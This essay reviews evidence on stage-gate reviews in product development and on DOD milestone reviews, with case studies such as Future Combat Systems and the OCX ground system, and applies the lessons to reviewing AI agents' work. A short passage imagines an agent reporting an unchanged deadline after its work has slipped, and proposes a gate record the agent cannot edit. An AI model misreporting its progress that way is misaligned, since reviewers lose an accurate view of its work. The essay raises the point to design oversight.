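In *Stage-Gate®* (2026), Cooper describes a major project as starting with an idea and passing through five stages: a quick look at the market and the technology, a business case, development, testing and launch. A gate precedes each stage, and each stage costs more than the one before. Cooper compares this to poker, in which players place larger bets as they see more cards.

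At a gate, the team presents deliverables agreed on in advance, such as customer research or a working prototype. The gatekeepers are usually senior managers from several departments who control the money and staff for the next stage. They judge the project against written criteria for readiness (whether the team has done what the next stage requires) and value (whether the product is still worth what it will cost). *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance* (Cooper and Edgett, 2012) lists five possible decisions.

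| Decision | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Go | The team gets the budget and staff for the next stage and a date for the next gate |
| Conditional go | The team continues, provided that it completes certain actions or certain events occur |
| Hold | A sound project waits because the timing is wrong or other projects need the resources more |
| Recycle | The team redoes missing or substandard deliverables |
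| Kill | All work and spending stop |

Cooper contrasts stage-gate reviews with NASA's phase reviews, in which reviewers judge how ready the technology is but not whether the project is still worth doing. Reviews of an agent's work are usually more like NASA's.

The number of gates depends on a project's risk rather than its length. Major projects have five, and companies often use a shorter three-stage version for small improvements. If each gate meeting took the same time, a project twice as long would need hardly any more of the gatekeepers' time. Keeping meetings to the same length requires short documents. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson company, cut its gate reports from 90 pages to fewer than five and expected gatekeepers to know the project before the meeting. The surveys that follow compare companies' commercial results but do not measure the hours gatekeepers spent or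 the faults they missed.

### What the best performers did differently

Cooper and Edgett surveyed 211 businesses with median annual sales of $1 billion. Respondents rated their own business on three scales from 0 to 10, covering the profitability of new products relative to research spending, success in meeting sales objectives, and success in meeting profit objectives. The best performers scored at least 7 on two of these scales and at least 4 on the third, while the worst scored 3 or less on two. The best performers reported almost three times the revenue of the worst, and almost twice as many of their projects met their sales and profit targets.

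| Practice | Best performers | Worst performers |
|---|---|---|
| A defined process from idea to launch | 90% | 44% |
| Heavy use of that process | 60% | 19% |
| A process that helps teams get resources | 70% | 23% |
| Written criteria for go and kill decisions | 85% | About 25% |
| Objective, fact-based gate decisions | Just over 50% | 15% |

Even weak performers commonly had a process on paper, but far fewer businesses used theirs. About half of all businesses in the sample held gate meetings that served as project updates and produced no decision. Gatekeepers often missed meetings, and only 37% of businesses said gatekeepers usually made high-quality contributions.

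These are large differences between small groups. The percentages fit groups of 20 best and 27 worst performers, which would mean that only about 155 of the 211 businesses answered the performance questions. If so, 18 of the 20 best performers had a defined process, compared with 12 of the 27 worst. With groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 20 to 70 percentage points.

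The survey also relied on respondents to judge both their company's results and its gates. A manager who thinks the business is doing well is likely to describe its decisions as objective too, so the two answers could rise together without one causing the other. Written criteria are easier to verify than objectivity, and the gap was just as wide for them, but a single survey cannot establish which came first, since profitable companies may have more time to write procedures.

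Cooper and Edgett also had a commercial interest in the result. They led the Product Development Institute, which owned the Stage-Gate trademark, and the survey went partly to the institute's mailing list. They visited five companies as well, but an expert panel had chosen these for their superb practices, so the visits could not show whether unsuccessful companies ran their gates the same way.

Cooper has since become less confident about what gates can achieve. In *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, Cooper and Zhao (2026) write that only 30% of projects approved for development succeed in the market, which they call worse than a coin toss. That comparison is misleading because few new product ideas start with even odds. If one idea in ten would have succeeded without gates, a 30% success rate would be a threefold improvement. Companies rarely learn what would have happened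 to the projects they killed, so nobody can say how good their selection was.

### More gates and stricter gates

Independent researchers have found less support for simply adding gates. NC State's *Finding Good Ideas* (2009) summarizes a survey by Montoya, Schmidt and Sarangee of 425 members of a professional association for product developers. The survey covered the initial screening of an idea, the review before development and the review before launch. New product performance was not associated with the number of review points, the number of criteria or the size of the review team. It was associated only with the reviewers' skill in using the criteria, and only at the initial screening.

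This may understate the value of extra gates. Companies in the survey used more review points for radical projects, which were also less likely to survive, so projects with many gates may have done badly because they were risky. The result for the initial screening is also weaker than it sounds, because an effect that is statistically significant at only one gate may still be about the same size at all of them.

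In the same survey, skill in applying marketing criteria mattered, but skill with financial and technical criteria did not. University at Buffalo's *Decision Gate 5*, a digest of research on product reviews, reports another survey with partly similar results. Companies that placed more weight on whether customers would accept the product had more success at every review, with coefficients between 0.24 and 0.30. Financial criteria also helped, with the coefficient rising from 0.18 before development to 0.42 after launch. Both surveys suggest that reviewers should keep asking whether the customer will want the result, which is easy to neglect when the next deliverable is technical.

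Strict gates can harm novel products. Sethi and Iqbal (2008), in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, surveyed 120 projects that used stage-gate. Where gatekeepers repeatedly enforced strict, objective criteria, projects became less flexible. Inflexible projects learned less, particularly when the company's technology was changing fast, and novel products sold worse as a result. A team that must meet the same criteria at the next gate has little reason to question them, even if customers start asking for something else.

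Conditional approvals did not prevent this harm. The survey shows that strictness can be damaging, but it does not show that a project would do better without gates, because every project in the sample used stage-gate.

Managers can also cancel a sound project at a gate because the company started it with too few people. *Get fat fast* (2010), a paper by van Oorschot and colleagues, analyzes projects such as software development, where managers usually underestimate the work and overestimate how quickly they can assemble a team. The stage-gate approach is to spend little at first. The small team then falls behind and works under pressure, some members leave, and the project misses its first deadline. The delay carries over into the second stage, and managers conclude that the project isn't viable. In the analysis, slightly more funding at the start turned some of these apparent failures into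 projects worth pursuing.

In *Resource Allocation Strategy for Innovation Portfolio Management*, however, Klingebiel and Rammer found that companies gained more from running many projects if they cut weak ones at later stages, and that the advantage was greatest for companies attempting more novel products. This is compatible with Sethi and Iqbal's result, because a company can drop poor projects late and still let the surviving teams change their plans.

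### Why weak projects keep their funding

Weak projects are hard to cancel in practice. Klingebiel and Esser's *Stage-Gate Escalation* (2020), a study of resource allocation at the phone maker Sony Ericsson, gives three reasons why a project can keep its funding from gate to gate. In the early stages, there is too much uncertainty for anyone to show that the business case is wrong. Better information is available later, but by then people are focused on finishing and rarely update the business case. If someone does revise it downward, the project gets more attention from the organization, which seems to make cancellation less likely.

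The same three patterns appeared in data from a second company. Data from two companies cannot show how common the problem is, and some projects that continued after a bad forecast may have been worth continuing. But the finding raises doubts about whether stage-gate reviews achieve their purpose, which is to keep early commitments small and make stopping easy.

Management researchers call the general problem escalation of commitment. Weeth, Prigge and Homburg (2019) write in *The Role of Departmental Thought Worlds in Shaping Escalation of Commitment* that escalation costs many firms billions of dollars. *Pulling the plug* (2020) gives the failure to stop less promising projects as a key reason for the falling returns on drug research.

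Individuals can also keep a project going. The University at Buffalo's digest describes a drug company with rigorous reviews and strict deadlines, where skillful champions still won support for their projects every time. The company then put managers who cared most about the evidence in charge of early reviews, and managers who cared most about commercial success in charge of later ones. According to the digest, this change improved productivity, but that claim is based on industry experience, not a controlled comparison.

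### A project that used up its slack unnoticed

Gatekeepers may also fail to notice that a project is in trouble. In *The Boiled Frog Syndrome in Project Management* (2014), van Oorschot summarizes a study of TechCar, a semiconductor company's project to develop a chip for car entertainment systems. The team was experienced, and Schaminee writes in *The risk of confirmation and conformation bias in project management* that the company had mature processes and sophisticated project management tools. The company cancelled the project after spending 85 weeks and €20 million on it.

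The underlying problem was a small but persistent shortage of staff. Each time the work fell behind, the managers extended the current stage and shortened the later ones, which left the final deadline and the slack unchanged on paper. They realized only in week 53 that the slack was gone. *Anatomy of a decision trap in complex new product development projects* (2013), the full study, calls this a decision trap and attributes it to "information filters" that blurred the team's view of the project's status.

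Suppose a project has five ten-week stages and five weeks of slack, and each stage takes two weeks longer than planned. At every review, the team reports a two-week delay and plans to make it up later. After three stages it has lost six weeks, more than its total slack, although no single report looked alarming.

At TechCar, most meetings brought a mix of good and bad news, and the team usually concluded that the project was late but not in serious trouble. It also focused on the schedule and budget problems, which seemed more pressing than the staff shortage causing them. Van Oorschot advises managers to look at how problems add up over the whole project, not only at what has changed since the last meeting.

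The study followed one project, and the researchers knew it had failed, which makes the warnings easier to recognize. Other projects may have had equally mixed news and recovered. But the team did not need hindsight to measure the slack, because it could have added up the delays at any time.

### Short cycles inside the stages

Many companies have tried to make stage-gate more flexible by combining it with agile development, a family of software methods in which teams work in short cycles and show users the result of each one. In the combination that Bergmann and Smolnik describe in *Structuring and managing the new product development process*, the gates remain, but the team divides the work within a stage into sprints of about one to four weeks. Each sprint ends with something a customer can react to, such as a rough prototype, a drawing or a computer simulation, and the team uses the reaction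 to plan the next sprint. Senior managers attend the reviews after sprints because physical products need costly resources.

The claimed benefits include faster development, better communication and higher morale, but Bergmann and Smolnik acknowledge that the evidence for them is limited. One of the few figures comes from Cooper, who found that 44.8% of the best-performing companies used cycles of building, testing, gathering feedback and revising, compared with 26.3% of average performers. Like the 2012 survey, this comparison shows what successful companies do, not whether the practice made them successful.

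*Modified stage-gate(r) regimes in new product development*, a survey of 72 automotive engineering managers, found that companies changed their formal process to make it more efficient without significantly sacrificing the novelty of their products. The survey measured changes to stage-gate in general, not the addition of sprints.

Hybrids of stage-gate and agile development can make projects harder to stop. Cooper and Zhao repeat a criticism that agile development becomes a "perpetual-go machine", in which an approved project moves from sprint to sprint while nobody reconsiders whether it is worth finishing. In some firms, senior managers stepped in because teams focused on the next two or three weeks had lost sight of the goal. Cooper and Zhao propose "dynamic gates", where a live display of a project's value, risk and progress prompts a review when the figures worsen. They looked for software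 that provides this display for product development and found none.

### What carries over to agents

In *Stage-Gate Agentic*, Cooper (2025) applies stage-gate to AI agents. He argues that an agent can produce a business case in hours or days at very little cost, so a gate meeting may soon cost more than letting the agent carry out the next step. He quotes a manager who compared such a meeting to "convening an executive meeting to approve a Google search". He proposes a revised process with three stages and three gates, in which people still make the decisions, but he reports no trials of it.

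His argument is sound if the purpose of a gate is to save the cost of the next stage. If the next day of agent work costs $50 in computing and a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, an hour-long meeting to decide whether to continue costs more than it could save. But the early gates in the bicycle example save the reviewer's time, and they would save just as much of it if the computing were free.

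Companies may still need gates to ration reviewers' time, which agents make the scarce resource. Suppose a manager has ten agent projects under way that will each need a four-hour final review. Spending 15 minutes on each to decide whether it is still worth finishing takes two and a half hours. Stopping the five least useful projects saves 20 hours of final review. Most guidance on agent checkpoints covers errors and risky actions and has little on whether a project is still worth finishing, which is the decision stage-gate was built for.

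Stopping an agent's task should be easier than stopping a product development project, since nobody loses a job and the company has spent little. Yet money was not the only reason that projects at Sony Ericsson survived. A reviewer who has approved four of an agent's five deliverables may also want to finish and be reluctant to reopen the specification. Because rework costs little, asking for one more correction also looks easier than starting again, even when restarting would take less effort. Whether reviewers keep failing agent tasks going for these reasons is untested.

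The drug company's remedy suggests having someone who did not approve the earlier stages decide whether to stop. That person would know the work less well and be less able to find faults. A company could therefore keep one reviewer on the project to look for errors and ask a second person only whether to continue.

Cooper and Zhao would go further and have gatekeepers approve a project by default, asking only whether there is a good reason not to proceed. With agents, this could mean that the agent starts the next stage while the reviewer is still reading the last one, and discards the new work if the reviewer finds a fault. Discarding a night of an agent's work is much cheaper than discarding weeks of a human team's. The agent would still have to wait before any irreversible action. A reviewer who finds a fault might also accept a patch instead of having the new work discarded, because the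 next stage is nearly finished. Another reason for caution is that conditional approval did not undo the harm from strict criteria in the projects Sethi and Iqbal surveyed.

Their main finding applies most clearly to the specification. If every gate checks the agent's work against the text approved on the first day, neither the agent nor the reviewer has much reason to ask whether that text is still right. A gate on novel work therefore needs a way to amend the specification as well as enforce it, especially in research, where the goal itself may shift.

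The TechCar study probably transfers best, because it concerns what reviewers see rather than what the work costs. An agent's report at each gate usually covers the latest deliverable, in which a few unresolved problems look normal. Running totals would show the trend by comparing the share of the budget used with the share of the plan finished, and by counting the problems still open since the first day and the departures from the specification. Software can produce these figures from the logs, and reading them takes about as long on a month-long task as on a week-long one. The totals would have drawn attention to the unanswered notes in Abdo and Brom's book project, but not to the bicycle company's zeros, which nobody had recorded as a problem.

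## Defense acquisition records: what milestone reviews cost and prevent

Companies rarely publish what their review gates cost or how the reviewed projects turned out. The United States Department of Defense (DOD) has less choice about disclosure, because Congress requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to audit its weapon programs regularly. These audits and several decades of cost reports show what formal gates cost on very large projects and how those projects turned out.

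### Three milestones and a faster route

A major weapon program normally passes three gates, and spending rises sharply after each one.

| Gate | What approval allows |
|---|---|
| Milestone A | Maturing the technologies the weapon will need |
| Milestone B | Designing and engineering the full system |
| Milestone C | Producing the weapon and delivering it to military units |

Milestone B also sets the cost and schedule baseline that auditors later use to measure growth. The deciding official may work in the Office of the Secretary of Defense or in one of the military services. GAO found that by 2019, authority over many programs had moved to the services, which are also the ones that want the weapons.

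Reviewers score each critical technology, meaning a new one that the weapon depends on, with a technology readiness level from 1 to 9. At level 1, scientists have observed only the basic principles. At level 6, a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, at level 7 it has worked in real conditions, and at level 9 the finished system has worked in actual use. GAO treats a technology as mature at level 7, or at level 6 for satellites because testing in space is difficult. Each score describes one technology, so high scores do not establish that the technologies work together.

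The middle tier of acquisition is a faster route meant to produce a working prototype or put a weapon into service within five years. Congress excluded these efforts from the legal definition of a major program, so they can proceed without Milestones A, B and C. Many later join the ordinary route to finish development.

### What a milestone decision costs

GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (2015) surveyed the managers of 24 programs that had recently faced Milestone B or C. Programs had to document up to 49 items, such as a test plan and a cost estimate. Documenting them took an average of over two years and 5,600 staff days, or about 25 people working for a year. Two programs that kept a tally reported 3,800 and 9,867 staff days.

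About half the time was spent on writing and half on review. As many as 56 offices at eight levels could review an Air Force program's acquisition strategy, some of them more than once. Each level generally waited for the one below to finish. Nine programs averaged 55 briefings each in the year and a half before Milestone B.

The 5,600 staff days leave out the reviewers' own time because program offices had no record of it, though that is the figure a company overseeing agents would most like to know. At an assumed $800 per staff day, the recorded labor cost about $4.5 million, less than 1% of the $480 million in research spending that made a program "major" at the time. GAO was less concerned about this cost than about the paperwork taking managers away from supervising contractors and dealing with risks.

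Officials rated 24 of the 49 items highly valuable, 20 moderately valuable and five less valuable. Program managers were more critical of the reviews, which they thought added high value to only 10% of the documents. But a manager whose optimistic plan has just been sent back is a poor judge of whether the review was useful, and GAO's samples were small and not representative.

DOD's first policy of this kind, in 1971, was seven pages long. Officials added requirements in response to real failures in cost estimating, testing and design. GAO accepted that each addition had a reason but questioned the total. Individual documents also grew. A Navy engineering plan went from 100 to 243 pages as reviewers asked for more, although the senior official responsible had asked for less. Removing requirements was harder. One fighter upgrade program sought 17 waivers and received two.

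The same growth could happen faster with agents, because an agent can write an extra document with almost no effort. If the bicycle company asked for 49 documents at a gate and its reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the review would take a full working day instead of an hour.

Some programs and companies decided much faster. Certain classified programs reported through a short chain to a small board and generally finished the process in two months. Five companies that GAO visited took between a few weeks and a few months. Their senior managers approved only a few critical documents and met the project team regularly, so they already knew the project when the review came. At Motorola Solutions the decision meeting typically lasted 30 minutes. These companies often made simpler products and would lose money if a product was late, so DOD could not expect the same results from copying their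 meetings.

### Whether stricter review goes with lower cost growth

The most careful test comes from David McNicol of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He was not a complete outsider, since he had been a deputy director of the Pentagon office that analyzed programs and their costs. *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2018) measured growth in unit cost, which is development and purchase cost divided by the number of weapons bought. It compared each program's Milestone B baseline with its last report, after removing inflation and adjusting for any change in the number bought.

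He then grouped completed programs by the review rules in force at Milestone B and by whether procurement budgets were tight or generous. Budgets matter because a service competing for scarce money has a reason to promise a low price. He also allowed for how long each program lasted.

The rules changed most in 1969. The earlier system, dating from 1964, had one milestone at first and later two. It favored single fixed-price contracts for development, production and often maintenance, which contractors signed before developing the weapon. Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard banned those contracts and introduced three milestones, a phase for proving technologies before full development, and a council to review programs.

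McNicol's *Have Changes in Acquisition Policy Influenced Cost Growth of Major Defense Acquisition Programs?* (2018), a companion paper, adds figures for programs that DOD exempted from some of its usual rules.

| Programs, by when they passed Milestone B | Average growth in unit cost |
|---|---|
| 1965–69, before Packard's reforms, tight budgets | 74% |
| 1970–80, after the reforms, tight budgets | 37% |
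| 1980s, freed from many DOD regulations, generous budgets | 48.6% |
| All programs from the same generous years | 20% |
| 1990s, three pilot programs with relaxed rules | 45.7% |
| All completed programs from 1994–2000 | 31% |

Average cost growth in defense programs halved after 1969. The later programs lasted longer, and more of them continued into periods of generous budgets. Both factors tend to raise cost growth, so neither explains the drop. The average fell because far fewer programs had extreme overruns, though ordinary overruns continued.

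Packard banned all-in-one contracts at the same time as he changed the gates, so it is hard to credit the gates with the drop in cost growth. Ten programs in the data used these contracts, and their costs grew by 86% on average. McNicol attributes a substantial part of the improvement to the ban alone. The ban probably does not explain all of it, since only four of the 16 pre-reform programs had such contracts. If the other 12 had matched the post-reform average of 37%, those four would have needed average growth of 185% to produce the pre-reform average of 74%.

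Further rule changes after 1980 brought no statistically significant reduction in cost growth. McNicol (2015), in *Are Changes in Acquisition Policy and Process and in Funding Climate Associated with Cost Growth?*, had already found no substantial or consistent effect in 151 programs that passed the gate between 1970 and 2007. He attributes this to Packard's system staying in place, which gave all later programs much the same review.

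Budget conditions made a larger difference. Of 110 programs approved in tight budget periods, 40 had cost growth of at least 50%, compared with four of 46 approved in generous ones. The Department of Defense's *Performance of Defense Acquisition System 2015* (2015) reports a similar contrast, with growth of about 30% for programs that set their baselines when budgets were tight and 10% for the rest.

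### Errors that were already in the approved plan

McNicol also estimated the sources of cost growth in 45 programs that passed Milestone B between 1987 and 2002. Their unit costs grew by 37% on average. About 12 points came from later decisions to change what the weapon could do, and at most four points came from poor management and outside events. The remaining 21 points or so came from unrealistic baselines. The split is rough because it relies on a Pentagon database and on comparisons between tight and generous years.

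This supports GitLab's advice to focus on reviewing the plan, where most of the error was. But plan reviews can miss such errors, since every one of those baselines had passed a review with independent cost estimates. McNicol suggests that reviewers may have had too many troubled programs to examine at once, or that the services resisted any correction that required more money. Senior officials may also have knowingly accepted the risk because the alternatives were to cancel or delay programs. More staff or a better checklist would help only with the reviewers' workload.

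Lower cost growth does not necessarily mean cheaper weapons. Suppose an aircraft will cost $140 million whatever anyone predicts. Its cost grows by 40% from a baseline of $100 million, but by only 8% from a baseline of $130 million. A reviewer who insists on the higher baseline saves nothing on the aircraft but helps officials decide whether to buy it. McNicol thinks underfunding adds little to the eventual price of a program. In the one published estimate he cites, rearranging other programs to cover the shortfall costs 2% to 8% of the baseline.

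The programs with relaxed rules come closest in these records to testing lighter review, and on average they did worse than other programs of their period. In a related experiment, DOD let contractors on six programs, nearly all satellites, make most design decisions as long as the system performed as promised. Officials wrote the expected savings into the baselines in advance. Five of the programs had high cost growth, and DOD cancelled the sixth. McNicol warns against concluding that the missing regulations would have held costs down, because nobody has traced which rules mattered. DOD also chose these programs rather than assigning them at random.

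Gates are supposed to stop bad projects as well as improve them, but the evidence that they stop them is even weaker. The Institute for Defense Analyses' *Evidence on the Effect of DoD Acquisition Policy and Process and Funding Climate on Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* reports no significant association between most changes in the review system and how often DOD cancelled programs.

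### Immature technology on the fast route

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 programs that DOD expects to cost more than $2.4 trillion in total. These are 75 major programs, 23 on the middle tier and six that have not yet started on a formal route. Major programs now take just over 12 years on average from their start to a first usable capability. The 43 that have reached that point took 132 months. Another 17 are expected to take 149 months, and six more have no current date for reaching it, mostly because long delays have forced them to replan.

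Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 middle-tier programs (45%) started with technologies at technology readiness level 6 or below, some at level 3 or 4. Of the eight such programs still in the middle tier, seven have technologies that need more work. GAO contrasts them with a new version of the F-15 fighter, which started with technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full production within five years. Updating an aircraft is easier than developing a new kind of missile, so the comparison overstates the effect of mature technology.

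Ordinarily, the person deciding at Milestone B must certify, after an independent assessment, that the technology has worked in a relevant environment. DOD's middle-tier policy has no clear equivalent. It calls for technology mature enough for a program to finish in five years, but doesn't specify a maturity level. Eleven programs started without identifying any critical technologies, so nothing prompted an assessment of whether those technologies were ready. Similarly, when an agent lists no assumptions, nothing prompts its reviewer to check them.

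### When the delivery date stops moving

In 2025, GAO reported that six major programs had delayed their first usable capability by more than a year. In 2026 it found only two such programs, but eight others had postponed earlier events, such as the start of operational testing or the decision to begin full production, without changing their delivery dates.

Suppose a program plans to start testing 24 months before delivery, and testing then slips by ten months. If the delivery date stays the same, the program has 14 months to test the weapon, fix what fails and decide on production. Either the original plan contained ten months of slack or the delivery date is no longer realistic, and the date alone doesn't show which. A delivery date is useful as a warning only if people move it when the work goes badly. On one submarine program, the official date had slipped six months, but the program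 expected the first vessel to be at least 18 months late.

Compressing the schedule also weakens the later reviews. A reviewer who finds a serious fault in month 12 of a 14-month test period must either delay delivery or let the fault through. With a year to spare, the reviewer could have asked for a repair. GAO expects the 12-year average to rise as the postponed work lengthens the schedules.

TechCar's managers hid their delays in the same way, by shortening the later stages. An agent could do this without intending to mislead, by reporting that the bicycle tool is still due on Friday after the charts have slipped from Wednesday to Thursday night. The company should keep the original date of every gate in a record the agent cannot edit, and ask at each gate how much time the remaining work now has compared with the first plan.

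### The November 2025 reforms

DOD published its Acquisition Transformation Strategy in November 2025 to get weapons to the forces faster. According to GAO, the strategy would have officials manage related programs together as a portfolio, adapt test plans to the size of each program, and use plans for maturing technology to oversee middle-tier programs. During rapid prototyping, readiness assessments could look only at how the parts work together. This would address integration errors, but it makes sense only when the parts themselves are ready, and in almost half of the middle-tier programs they were not.

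In July 2026, GAO recommended that DOD require fast programs to start with only mature technologies or to develop immature ones separately. DOD agreed, and GAO lists the recommendation as open until it can confirm what DOD has done. DOD may not consistently follow such a requirement, since GAO found in 2006 that it "frequently bypasses key steps" of its own acquisition policy.

This advice fits GAO's 2015 call for fewer documents and reviewers. A single strict condition for starting takes less effort to check than 49 requirements, and it stops the riskiest work before other work depends on it. For an agent, the equivalent is to settle the doubtful part of a job in a short, separate task. The bicycle company could first find out whether anyone can estimate demand at a station with missing records, and begin the week-long build only if the answer is yes.

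### What can be learned when every program has reviews

Major programs have had milestones since 1964, so these records cannot show what would happen without them. McNicol's comparison around 1969 is between two kinds of review, as is any comparison of the middle tier with the ordinary route. His finding that later reforms made little difference does not mean that review itself makes none. The finding also partly concerns written policy, which may differ from what officials enforced.

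The records also leave out some of the most informative cases. McNicol analyzed only programs that had finished by 2016, so his averages exclude four of the five programs approved in the late 1990s that had very high cost growth. The records also omit programs that a service never proposed because it expected reviewers to reject them, although discouraging such proposals may be one of the main benefits of a review.

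Estimates of where cost growth began are less vulnerable to this problem, because they compare errors within programs that all had reviews. They do not show how many more errors there would have been with fewer gates. Measuring that would require deliberately varying the number of gates, and DOD starts too few major programs to do this well. A company that gives agents hundreds of similar tasks a month could randomly assign each task two gates or five, then record the reviewers' hours and every fault that turned up afterward.

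## Case histories of weapon programs that passed reviews while immature

Four programs, one each from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force, show how officials come to approve work that isn't ready. Cost records cover many programs but don't show this. GAO has audited all four programs and is the main source on them, so these accounts lean toward its view of what counts as ready.

### Future Combat Systems

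The Army wanted to replace its heavy armored forces with vehicles light enough to fly on a C-130 transport plane. Future Combat Systems (FCS) would link 18 kinds of vehicle, drone, sensor and munition through a wireless network, so soldiers could hit an enemy before the enemy saw them.

DOD policy preferred technologies to reach readiness level 7 before full development but accepted level 6. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), the Army also accepted less mature technologies if it expected them to reach level 6 by a design review in July 2006, three years after the gate.

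GAO's *Issues Facing the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2003) lists the Army's readiness scores for 31 critical technology areas. Seven were at level 6 or already had their own funded development program, ten were between levels 5 and 6, ten were at level 5, and four were lower. GAO praised the scoring as open and based on approved criteria. An independent panel confirmed the scores but still concluded that they supported approval and that the plans for reducing risk were reasonable. The program went ahead even though reviewers had accurate evidence that it was immature.

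On 17 May 2003, the responsible under secretary approved full development, with 14 follow-up actions and a repeat of the whole review in November 2004. Cooper would call this a conditional go. The plan assumed that everything would mature at once. By GAO's 2004 count, the Army needed 53 critical technologies, 157 systems from outside the program and 34 million lines of software. It had allowed five and a half years to reach a production decision in November 2008, but the first test of all the parts together was due in early 2010. The Army intended to start production even if some parts weren't ready in 2008.

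If each of the 53 technologies had an independent 95% chance of arriving on time (an assumed figure), the chance of all of them doing so would be only 7%. The Army had planned for some failures by allowing itself to change requirements and postpone technologies, but the parts depended on one another. Light vehicles could survive without heavy armor only if the network worked, and an internal study found that the network needed ten times the radio bandwidth available.

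Most requirements also had not been technically analyzed before the gate, according to RAND's Army-commissioned study *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012). The Army treated the C-130 limit as non-negotiable, although experts warned that the vehicles' permitted weight was too close to the plane's maximum load.

The vehicles' weight and the amount of software both increased. In 2008, five years after approval, GAO found critical technologies still immature and requirements still unfinished. Congress had already ordered DOD to decide in early 2009 whether to continue the program (GAO, *Defense Acquisitions*, 2007). DOD cancelled it that year, before the joint test.

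The Army had allocated about $22 billion to FCS for 2004 through 2009. In 2004 it estimated that the whole program would cost $92 billion, which covered only 14 of the 18 systems. General Ross Thompson, an Army acquisition official, later put the total at about $159 billion in a statement that DefenceTalk republished. Some of the increase came from additions to the program, and Thompson disputed GAO's figures for cost growth. He also said the technologies were "where they need to be".

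The Army kept some Future Combat System (FCS) technology for its existing brigades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) “Spin-Outs” and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)*. DOD then approved a first production lot of this equipment while acknowledging that it was immature and unreliable, as GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* reported in 2010. One FCS vehicle was meant to replace the Bradley infantry vehicle, but in 2026 the Army is still developing a replacement, with two contractors working on prototypes.

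### The Constellation-class frigate

The Navy planned to build 20 Constellation-class frigates, small warships for fighting submarines, ships and aircraft. GAO's standard for shipbuilding is to finish the basic and functional design, which settles the ship's structure and main systems, before construction starts. The Navy did not hold the program to that standard. It awarded a single contract for detailed design and construction in April 2020 and committed over $3.4 billion to six ships before the basic and functional design was complete, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026).

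The main evidence was a frigate the Italian Navy already had. U.S. Navy officials assumed they could adapt it with limited changes, but meeting American requirements took far more work than they expected. By September 2025, more than three years after construction began, the functional design was only 87% complete.

The changes added weight, and by July 2025 the shipbuilder's weight estimate had grown by more than 1,100 metric tons. Even if each change was reasonable, their combined weight could still become a problem for the ship. The Navy considered allowing a heavier ship, which would probably have affected its speed, range and buoyancy. Other ideas included removing backup systems, leaving primer off the steel plating and reducing the firefighting equipment.

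The program still passed its reviews. Navy officials said they validated the design's maturity in May 2025 and the shipyard's readiness to increase production in June. In November, the Navy cut the program from 20 ships to two and stopped work on four of the six under contract. The Navy attributed the decision to a change in strategy, while GAO called it a predictable result of starting construction too early.

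The Navy may also cancel the two remaining ships. In March 2026, it told the shipbuilder to stop ordering materials for them while it reviewed whether to finish them. Officials plan to spend $2 billion on other work and training for the shipyard.

The Navy's next frigate will be based on a Coast Guard cutter. Officials say they can leave the cutter's hull and main systems unchanged because they have matched the technical requirements to the new frigate's mission, which differs from the Constellation's. The Constellation program also started from an existing ship, so the outcome depends on whether the Navy avoids changing this one.

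### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III nuclear missile. The program covers the missile and its command system and replaces the silos and launch control centers. It passed Milestone B in September 2020.

GAO's published assessment gives little detail on the evidence reviewers saw that day, but it records that when development began, the program had neither tested an integrated prototype, physical or digital, nor documented plans to test one. The approval therefore assumed that the Air Force could estimate the cost of the whole system before anyone had put its parts together. In January 2024, the Air Force reported to Congress that the cost per missile had passed a legal limit. In July, DOD certified that the program should continue but withdrew the Milestone B approval.

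The estimated cost is now more than $129 billion, nearly $35 billion above the first estimate. This figure is provisional because engineers are still designing the silos and launch centers. The Air Force considers the missile the most mature part, but several missile components had problems in ground tests. By early 2026, more than five years after the approval, four of the program's 15 critical technologies were mature and programmers had written about 18% of the software. GAO's full analysis of the cost growth is restricted, so its public reports do not establish which original assumption contributed most to it.

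The Air Force expects to restart formal development in December 2026 and put the missile into service in the early 2030s. It is building a full-scale prototype silo. To learn about the missile sooner, it has changed the first five test flights to launch from a pad above ground, beginning in 2027. It has postponed the first launch from a silo, which will test the missile and silo together, from March 2028 to the spring or early summer of 2030.

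### The GPS ground control system

The Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX) was software meant to replace the ground system that controls the GPS satellites. In July 2025, the Space Force accepted its two main blocks from the contractor, Raytheon. The acceptance criteria left out some of the requirements for the complete system because testing of those was unfinished.

DOD's testing office found that the software met its key requirements except for keeping GPS time accurate. The program office approved several deviations and waivers so that the Space Force could accept it. For the upcoming tests and rehearsals, the Space Force planned to have the old system keep the time, so testing could go ahead without the function known to be faulty. The testing office supported acceptance even though it rated the system's ability to withstand cyberattacks as a high risk.

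Testers found more faults when they tried previously untested functions, such as moving satellites and scheduling work. They then found extensive problems when they ran OCX with the rest of the GPS system. Between September and November, the Space Force studied what it would take to finish OCX and to upgrade the old system. It concluded that finishing OCX carried much more schedule risk, and it terminated the program in April 2026.

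OCX had taken more than 13 years and over $7 billion. The Space Force is upgrading the old system instead, and it cannot fully use some of the most advanced features of satellites already in orbit until that work is done. The parallel study took less than three months and compared the project with an alternative. A reviewer who asks only how close the work is to completion does not make that comparison.

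### Four causes of premature approval

These programs suggest four ways that unready work can pass a review. The remedies in the table are inferences from these cases, and none of the four programs tested them.

| Cause | Clearest example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria set too low | FCS could count a forecast of readiness as readiness | Accept only results that someone has demonstrated |
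| Criteria waived | The Space Force accepted OCX without accurate timekeeping | Give each waiver a deadline, and stop the work if it passes |
| Evidence about parts, not the whole | FCS had 31 separate scores and no joint test before production | Test a simple version of the whole early |
| Reviewers with reasons to approve | Army leaders wanted FCS to be hard to stop | Let someone decide who loses nothing if the work stops |

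The four causes overlap, since reviewers who want a project to go ahead are more likely to accept low criteria or grant waivers. FCS shows all four. Army officials told GAO that the program had not really been ready but that they had needed to create "irreversible momentum" to change the Army's culture, reasoning that makes a gate's power to stop the work a disadvantage.

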